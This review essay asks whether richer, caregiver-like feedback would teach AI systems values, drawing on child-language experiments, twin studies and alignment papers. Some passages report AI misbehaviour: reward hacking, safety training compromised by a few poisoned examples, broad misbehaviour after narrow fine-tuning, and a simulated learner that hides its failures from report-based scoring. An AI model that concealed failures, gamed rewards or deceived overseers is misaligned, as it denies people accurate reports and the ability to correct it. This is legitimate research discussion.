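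For each signal, the researchers trained a reward model to predict the score of the caregiver's reply from the child's utterance alone. They then used these predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, with no real or simulated caregiver talking to the language model. They repeated the whole process from several random starting points to reduce the influence of chance.

### Which signals improved the sentences

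Another program, trained on conversations between children and caregivers, judged whether the models' sentences were grammatical. The table shows how much each signal changed the probability of a grammatical sentence, compared with the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Signal used as the reward | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +0.077 | +0.060 |
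| Clarification requests | +0.050 | +0.031 |
| Acknowledgements | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| Affective feedback | −0.038 | −0.031 |
| Semantic contingency | −0.092 | −0.061 |

For models that started with 1 million words, rewarding structural alignment produced about eight more grammatical sentences in every hundred, while rewarding semantic contingency produced about nine fewer. The small gains from acknowledgements could be due to chance. Models that started with 100,000 words gave erratic results and often produced strings that weren't words.

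Liu and colleagues suggest that structural alignment works because caregivers speak correctly, and so are more likely to reuse a child's pattern when it is correct, even if they aren't trying to teach grammar. A model rewarded for patterns that caregivers reuse will therefore tend to favour correct ones.

Semantic contingency may have failed because caregivers often repair a child's sentence while keeping its meaning. A parent who answers "He a lion" with "Yes, he is a lion" stays very close to the child's meaning, so the reward model may learn to score faulty sentences highly. The model trained on this signal wrote "he a lion" and "a big flower red". It also used more content words, such as nouns and verbs, than before, and had a more varied vocabulary than models trained on the other caregiver signals. This fits earlier studies that linked contingent replies to growth in children's vocabulary.

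Affective feedback made the models' sentences longer, as in "i will put it over here if i put it in there". Parents may praise an ambitious attempt whether or not it is correct. The estimates in the table already account for the greater chance of mistakes in longer sentences, so length alone can't explain the drop in grammaticality.

From each signal, the models learned whatever tended to accompany it in real conversations, regardless of what caregivers wanted to teach. Similarly, an assistant rewarded with thanks from letting agents could learn to write long letters if those happened to receive the warmest thanks.

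### Better sentences without better test scores

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence, such as "The dogs in the park are jumping", a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, "The dog in the park are jumping". On two large sets of such pairs, BLiMP and Zorro, no caregiver signal reliably improved the models' scores. Nikolaus and Fourtassi had found the same for clarification requests.

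Reinforcement learning can improve these scores. The language models did better on both BLiMP and Zorro when the researchers trained a reward model on labelled sentences from those benchmarks. But the labels showed which sentences were grammatical, which is far more information than a caregiver's "Hm?" conveys.

The models may have just learned to use safe patterns more often. After training on structural alignment, one wrote "he is a turtle" and "i am a monkey", but also "we are a good boy", which follows the same pattern and is wrong. Or the tests may cover the wrong mistakes. Fourtassi reports that at least 40 per cent of children's grammatical errors leave out a required element, like the missing "I" in "Need some milk", and BLiMP and Zorro don't target such errors. Deciding between these explanations would take new tests based on the errors that children and models make.

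### A simulated parent who wants to understand

Xu, Ralston and colleagues (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, tested RLHF as a model of child language learning in live conversations. They hypothesized that children first learn to say something meaningful, then use other people's reactions to make themselves understood. They trained a very small model on about 725,000 words of parents' speech to infants up to a year old. The model then talked with Google's Gemini, which played the parent in some 200 everyday scenes.

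Gemini also rated each of the model's utterances from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to understand, and this rating was the reward. Under the instructions given to Gemini, an utterance could be intelligible without being grammatical. Over about 4,000 rounds of training, the average rating rose by roughly 12 points, and the model's utterances became more like those of 20-month-olds.

The model's grammar did not improve. The researchers gave it a version of the wug test, in which a child sees one made-up "wug", then another, and has to say there are two "wugs". The model got 5 of 11 items right before the conversations and 4 afterwards. On a test of word meanings, it picked the odd one out of three words 51 per cent of the time before and 52 per cent after. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time.

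This result fits the pattern in Liu's experiment, since the reward was for being understood and that is what improved. But the evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks, because Gemini provided both the reward and the final measure. When GPT-4 rated a sample of the same utterances, its scores correlated only moderately with Gemini's (0.57).

Simulated parents may also react differently from real ones. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared real conversations with ones that GPT-4 wrote. Fragments, which include hesitations and brief responses such as "mhm", made up 39 per cent of utterances in real conversations with children over three, but only 5 per cent in those written for a five-year-old. Each turn in the GPT-4 conversations was also closer in meaning to the previous one, with an average similarity of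 0.46 compared with 0.26 in the real conversations. An experiment using such conversations would have too few signals like "Hm?" and too much semantic contingency. A much smaller model came closer to the real share of fragments after training on real transcripts.

In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) also found that feedback improved a narrow skill. They trained a model on real conversations between children and caregivers, then trained it further in several ways. Four rewards based on a larger model's answers or judgements had mixed or harmful effects. Training on comparisons between a child's real reply and a random one worked better, raising the model's accuracy at recognising the fitting reply from 64.3 to 68.4 per cent. Neither approach improved its scores on grammar tests.

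### What one number per utterance leaves out

Liu and colleagues reduced each of the four signals to a single number per utterance, so their experiment compares what the signals are about, such as sentence patterns or warmth, but not how rich the channels are. A mother's "He is a lion" shows her child where the missing "is" belongs, but the model received only a score predicting how closely she would match the child's pattern. If it had received her words, semantic contingency might have helped its grammar.

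The transcripts left out most non-verbal signals. The software judged warmth from the words alone, so it could not tell a delighted "that's amazing" from a flat one. The low score for affective feedback is therefore weak evidence of what infants learn from a warm voice.

In other ways, the models had an easier task than a child does. A caregiver may ignore a mistake, or say "Hm?" because a passing lorry made the child hard to hear. The reward model averaged out much of this inconsistency by learning from many families, then scored every sentence the language model wrote.

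*Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (Ma, Wang and Chai, 2024) comes closer to testing a richer signal. A student model tried to produce language, received a reward and saw demonstrations by a teacher model. The student learned words faster, and both its attempts and the demonstrations contributed.

### How to test values

None of these experiments tested values. Learning that "he is a lion" is a better sentence than "he a lion" doesn't teach a model that biting people is wrong, and the signals that help with grammar may be useless for teaching morality. Structural alignment, for example, has no obvious connection to whether a child has hurt someone.

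Some materials for an experiment on values already exist. Medical Xpress' *The emergence of moral foundations in children's speech* (2024) describes how Aida Ramezani and colleagues searched 44 collections in CHILDES for words about moral matters such as harm and fairness. *The emergence of moral foundations in child language development* provides a labelled set of moral remarks by children and caregivers. *Mini Minds* (2023) tested two small language models on ETHICS, a set of moral judgement tasks. The models generally beat earlier baselines on the single-sentence tasks, but one had been trained on those tasks and the other was given examples of them, so the results don't show what a model can learn from caregivers' reactions.

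Choosing a model to teach is difficult because a two-layer model can't make use of an explanation, and a large model has already been trained on text saying that biting hurts. Researchers could avoid this problem by inventing harms for a large model to learn about. In a made-up world, humming might hurt one kind of creature, while stacking red stones only makes a mess. Parents who knew these facts would watch a character do both and react as they would to their own child.

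Every model would learn from the same recorded reactions, but researchers would pass on different amounts of each:

| Group | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| 1 | A number for how strongly the parent objected |
| 2 | The number, and which act the parent was looking at |
| 3 | The same, with a description of the parent's face and tone |
| 4 | All of this, with the parent's words |

SDPO, which re-scores an answer with feedback in the prompt, could handle all four, so every group would be trained by the same method. Another group would receive full reactions paired with the wrong acts, much as some mothers in Goldstein's babbling study smiled at the wrong moments.

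The test would use harms that no parent had reacted to. The model might have to decide, for example, whether to start a machine that hums in the next room, or whether to lie to a creature so that it walks into a noisy hall. In some cases, a parent should say that humming is fine today, because preschoolers think harm is wrong even when people allow it. Researchers should measure both what the model chooses from a list and what it does unprompted, since Liu's two kinds of test produced different results for grammar.

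If all four groups behaved equally well in the situations they had trained on, but the group with the parents' words did better on the new harms, that would be good evidence that richer feedback helps a model learn values. If the group with only numbers did just as well on the new harms, the extra detail would have been unnecessary, at least for harms as simple as these.

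## Whether the comparison between children and AI holds

Until someone runs such an experiment, the case that richer feedback would teach AI systems better values rests partly on a comparison with children. The argument has four premises:

1. Children acquire their values largely through caregivers' signals.
2. The richness of those signals explains much of how well children acquire values.
3. AI systems learn from their trainers' signals in a relevantly similar way.
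4. The signals AI systems get are poorer.

The conclusion is that richer signals would teach AI systems better values. There are serious objections to each of the four premises. Even if all of them were true, the conclusion could still be false, because someone who doesn't notice or mind harm can still give a very rich signal.

### What children bring with them

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain, doubts that caregivers' signals play the main role. In *Heritability*, he says he thinks parents are merely part of the environment where children learn, rather than their trainers. In his account, evolution has given each child's brain its own reward function, which parents can't rewrite.

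Byrnes illustrates the difference with a program that learns the board game Go only by playing against hired people. The program learns to exploit the players' weaknesses. They affect what it learns, but it doesn't imitate them or try to do what they want. If they wanted it to play more cautiously, they would have to lose on purpose whenever it did. In RLHF, a rater who wants more caution can just pick the more cautious of two answers.

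In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two innate rewards that could make a child care about other people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that the friend feels bad. Approval Reward is the same reaction when the friend is thinking about you. A girl who has bitten her brother might feel bad because he is in pain (Sympathy Reward) and because he is angry with her (Approval Reward). Both are hypotheses, and scientists have not yet identified some of the brain cells that Byrnes's explanation requires.

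A child who wants approval still has to find out what people approve of. Byrnes thinks children take on the values of people they like or admire, who are often slightly older children rather than their parents. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* gives a similar account, in which people have psychological mechanisms for picking up rules, following them and punishing those who break them, but the rules come from the society around them. On both accounts, signals from other people still matter, including people who aren't caregivers, and they work because the child already cares.

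### What twin studies can and cannot show

Research on heritability raises a different doubt about caregivers' influence. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If a trait has a correlation of r(I) between identical twins and r(F) between fraternal twins, the simplest estimates are

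genes = 2 × (r(I) − r(F))

shared family environment = 2 × r(F) − r(I)

everything else = 1 − r(I)

For example, if the correlations are 0.5 and 0.25, genes explain half of the differences, family environment explains none, and everything else explains the other half. Byrnes reports roughly this pattern for most adult traits, including personality. The formulas can mislead when genes act in combination, but adoption studies avoid that problem and usually give similar results. Biological siblings end up about as similar when they grow up apart as when they grow up together.

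There are exceptions, and even a small effect may be worth having. Most of these studies cover ordinary middle-class homes, so they provide little evidence about severe neglect or poverty. Family environment also strongly affects which religion or political party people identify with, though not how liberal or conservative they are overall.

A more basic limit is that heritability is about differences between people. In a town where every family speaks English, family environment explains none of the differences in native language, even though every child learned English from other people. Similarly, if almost all parents object to biting, their reactions could teach every child that biting is wrong without showing up in a twin study.

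Parents may also treat two of their children differently, and twin studies then count the effect under "everything else". *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood* (Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, 2025) looked for such effects in 2,232 British twins. When the twins were 5 and 10, their mothers talked about each of them for five minutes, and raters scored how warm or dissatisfied the mothers sounded. When the twins were 18, a different interviewer rated each twin's personality without knowing the earlier scores.

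Within pairs of identical twins, interviewers rated the twin who had received more affection as more open, conscientious and agreeable. They found no difference in extraversion or neuroticism. The effects were small, but they remained after the researchers accounted for maltreatment, the twins' behavioural and emotional problems at age 5, and family support at 18. Genes and the shared home can't explain the result, since identical twins have both in common.

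An older review that Byrnes cites could not distinguish the effect of such differences in parenting from zero, so other researchers should try to replicate the finding. The finding also doesn't directly test the claim about values, because an agreeable 18-year-old may still have poor moral judgement, and the study used the mothers' speech to measure their affection, not how informatively they reacted to what their children did.

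### How much richness explains

Much of the evidence that children need rich signals comes from cases such as the Romanian institutions, where children lacked a family as well as responsive feedback. Experiments that changed only the timing of a mother's smiles isolate the effect of feedback better, but they measured babbling rather than children's values.

Caregivers' signals also vary between cultures. In some communities, adults spend much less time face to face with babies than the parents in most of these experiments do. Parents' ideas about teaching also differ. *Heritability* quotes a Javanese shellfish diver who said that when she tried to watch her mother at work, her mother shoved her away and told her to find her own shellfish. Parents in rural Turkey valued obedience most in children and independence least.

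Neither example measures how parents react when a child hurts someone. But if children in all these places learn that hurting people is wrong, as Dahl's account suggests, the richness of one caregiver's signals is a poor measure of the information a child can learn from.

### What a language model has already read

Unlike a one-year-old, a language model has been trained on countless written descriptions of lies, injuries and anger before anyone rates its responses. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes growing evidence that models gain much of their competence in this first stage, called pretraining, and relatively little in later training. The main difficulty is getting models to use that competence reliably.

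If this is true of values, a thin signal may be enough, because it only has to select a standard that the model can already represent. A model that has read many tenants' complaints might already be 90 per cent sure that the buried rent rise is the problem. A learner that considers eight faults equally likely would get 3 bits from a critique naming the rent rise. This model would get only log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, so a rating of 2 might work almost as well.

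But sparse feedback can also steer a model towards the wrong standard. When researchers rewarded a model for cheating, a sentence or two giving it permission to cheat largely determined whether it behaved worse in other situations. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites a finding that as few as ten examples designed to do so can compromise a model's safety training. In experiments the paper describes, later training on computer code weakened safety less than training on general chat or helpful answers, because code has little in common with the material that teaches safe behaviour.

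*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether better pretraining material gives models lasting protection against misbehaviour. It compared models pretrained on different material about AI. Some misbehaved much less than others at first. The researchers then trained all of them on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Every model began to misbehave more broadly, and no choice of pretraining material consistently helped. Pretraining material therefore affects a model's initial behaviour, but later feedback can still change that behaviour a great deal.

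Infants may start from a very different place than AI systems. When a baby cries, food arrives, and when she raises her arms, she goes up in the air. One speculative view is that babies therefore spend much of their first year and a half modelling themselves and their caregiver as a single unit. On this view, they learn to keep the unit working before anyone teaches them rules, and the rules later build on that relationship. Babies' distress when a caregiver's face goes still fits this view, but it also fits the simpler idea that they have learned to expect a reply.

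A language model has never depended on a caregiver in this way. Minai (2025) points out in *Bounded Alignment* that it also lacks the drives that motivate animals, such as hunger, curiosity and, in humans, a desire for approval. Training on ratings changes a model whether or not it has anything like a desire to be liked.

These differences weaken the analogy, but they don't all count against richer feedback. Parents can influence a child only through drives the child already has, and a child may ignore a parent who seems unfair. Developers have more direct control, so a misleading rating can change a model without persuading it of anything. The quality of feedback could therefore matter more for AI systems than for children.

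### Whether AI systems get poorer signals

The claim that AI systems learn from thin signals fits InstructGPT, whose reward model received only rankings, better than it fits current systems. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers trained a model in values such as safety, accuracy and helpfulness. They gave it demonstrations of writing, fact-finding and conversation, then combined automatic checks, written marking criteria for each task, and reward models calibrated against human judgements. People also evaluated the model regularly during training.

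Other developers use written constitutions, which can explain values, reasons and exceptions in more detail than an infant could follow. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) offers evidence that learning from documents is especially effective for robust alignment. The researchers compared training on documents with instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, but they lacked the computing power for a clean comparison.

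A constitution is not feedback in the ordinary sense, because nobody writes it in response to a particular letter. It can explain why people should see bad news at once, but a person or an AI judge still has to notice when a letter hides a rent rise. By contrast, a parent's sharp "ah-ah!" comes at the right moment but gives no reason.

| | Parent's reaction to a one-year-old | Rating of a model's answer | Written constitution |
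|---|---|---|---|
| Shows what was wrong | Often, through timing and gaze | Shows only that the answer was poor | Only when someone applies it to the answer |
| Gives reasons | Sometimes, but the child may not understand them | No | Yes |
| Comes with the reaction of the person harmed | Often, if that person is present | Rarely | No, but it can describe the harm |

AI systems now receive far more explanation than infants do, but they seldom receive reactions from the people their work affects, such as a tenant who opens a letter the system wrote.

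### Caregiving as a model for alignment

Some writers compare AI training with childcare for reasons that don't depend on how rich the signals are. Brian Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, argues that each method of training AI implies a different relationship. A developer who writes a reward function is like a manager setting incentives for a subordinate. A system that works out people's goals by watching them is more like an apprentice learning from a teacher. RLHF aims for the answer a focus group would like best.

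Christian thinks these methods have been moving towards a caregiving relationship, mainly one in which the AI system looks after the person. They still lack much of what a good caregiver does, such as sometimes refusing what a child asks for and trying to help the child need less care.

Parents use rewards too, and they run into some of the same failures as AI developers. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and she began making him drink water to earn more. When the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again. The virtual dogs in Ho's experiments could collect treats in the same way. Christian sees a parent's reward as a short-term tactic that serves broader aims, and reward as the foundation of reinforcement learning.

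The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that parents have always faced a version of the alignment problem. They raise intelligent, independent people who share many of their values but can change or reject them. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations learned and give children a safe place to experiment and form new goals for a changing world. Gopnik thinks AI developers could learn from how caregivers balance guidance and independence.

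It is not clear that developers should want the same balance. A parent may be glad when a grown child rejects an outdated rule, but a developer may have reason to worry if a model rejects a rule against deceiving people. Gopnik replies that greater intelligence may inevitably bring greater autonomy. Minai also thinks perfect control is impossible, because a generally intelligent system needs creativity and independence to be useful. Minai thinks the realistic aim is behaviour that almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time, which is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people.

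That standard may be too low for a system far more powerful than any person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes considers giving human-like social drives to a future AI that, unlike today's language models, works like a brain. With Sympathy Reward alone, the AI might keep everyone drugged and happy. Approval Reward could counteract this by making the AI care about honesty and people's own wishes.

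But Approval Reward may keep people honest partly because they might get caught, and a superintelligent system could tell lies that nobody would detect. Byrnes answers that people also take pride in their virtues, and may even care how they would look to a fictional character, whom they can't deceive or manipulate. Byrnes presents this as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, and was undecided between them for a long time.

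Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, questions whether people's values are fully formed before anyone tries to teach them to a machine. Rousse argues that people develop values by caring for things, putting their concerns into words and acting on them. If so, a written critique could do more than convey the letting agent's values. While explaining a rating of 2 stars, the agent might realise for the first time that they care whether tenants notice the rent rise. Choosing a star rating alone would give them less reason to think about it.

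### A proof about indifference

The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI "maternal instincts", so that powerful systems care for people as a mother cares for her child. Balogh (November 2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine must first learn to care, so it has to start as the child. The paper includes a theorem about when learning cannot produce care.

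The theorem concerns a learner that tries only to maximise its own expected reward:

J(θ) = expected sum over steps t of γ^t × r(s, a)

θ is the set of numbers inside the learner, r(s, a) is its reward for taking action a in situation s at step t, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Training may use any rule that depends only on J and the starting value of θ.

Suppose two worlds differ only in which outcomes harm another person. Events unfold the same way in both, and the learner sees the same things and earns the same rewards. According to the theorem, the learner will go through exactly the same training in both worlds and end up behaving identically.

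The proof relies on the fact that what counts as harm affects neither the learner's rewards nor how events unfold, so J is the same in both worlds. Since the learner also starts from the same θ, its first update is the same, and so is every later one. Balogh also ran a simulation with every harm label reversed, and the learner's training was bit-for-bit identical.

Suppose an assistant drafts letters to tenants, and its only reward is the letting agent's rating. Agents rate the letters the same way whether or not tenants overlook a rent rise. Even if tenants enjoyed discovering a rise too late, the ratings would be the same, so training would produce the same assistant.

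Richer feedback from the agent would not necessarily help. A corollary shows that the learner stays indifferent under any learning rule if none of its sources, including praise and examples to imitate, depends on what happens to the other person. Balogh calls a source that does depend on it a witness. A thumbs-down from a tenant who missed the rise would be a witness, while a page of criticism about the agency's house style would not.

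The distinction also separates Byrnes's two social drives. Sympathy Reward would act as a built-in witness because it depends on how another person seems to feel. Approval Reward depends on what people think of the learner, so it works as a witness only if those people notice the harm and object to it.

### Thirsty people and poisoned water

Balogh tested ways to produce care in a small simulated world. People become thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned. The learner has two steps to help each person, but it can do its own task for a reward instead. Helping earns thanks worth 3 points.

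Thanks and penalties stop preventing harm when the learner's own task is worth enough points. If causing harm loses the learner 10 points, it chooses to cause harm once its task earns more than 13. Balogh therefore added a separate score, from 0 to 1, for how acceptable each action is to the person affected. If any action scores at least ½, the learner can't choose one that scores less, however many points it would earn.

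The score has to come from the right source. Failing to help someone in time should score 0.2. Suppose a fraction f of the learning signal comes instead from a voice that says everything is fine and gives every action a 1. The score then settles at

(1 − f) × 0.2 + f × 1

which reaches ½ when f is 0.375. From that point, the limiting score no longer marks neglect as unacceptable, even though most of the signal still comes from what happens to the thirsty person.

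In another test, the learner could also take an action that concealed its failures. One version got its scores from reports, which always described hiding as fine. It hid on almost every step and caused about 22 times as much harm as was unavoidable, but the reports showed none. A version whose scores depended on the person's actual condition caused only the unavoidable harm. RLHF has the same problem when raters judge an assistant by a log that leaves out its errors.

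This world is much simpler than a letting agency. It has only 27 kinds of situation and action that matter for care, and the guarantees assume that the learner can correctly predict what its actions will do. People also supplied the definition of harm, which is much of what value learning is meant to provide. A language model would first have to work out from ordinary text who needs help and what would hurt them.

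The theorem does not imply that language models must be indifferent, and Balogh says that richer training might produce care. Language models are trained on accounts by people who were harmed, including tenants who found out about a rent rise too late, so some of their training data does depend on other people's welfare. But a model that can predict that tenants will mind can still learn to hide the rise if letting agents reward that. Asking tenants to rate the letters too would add feedback from the people affected, even if each tenant gave only a number.
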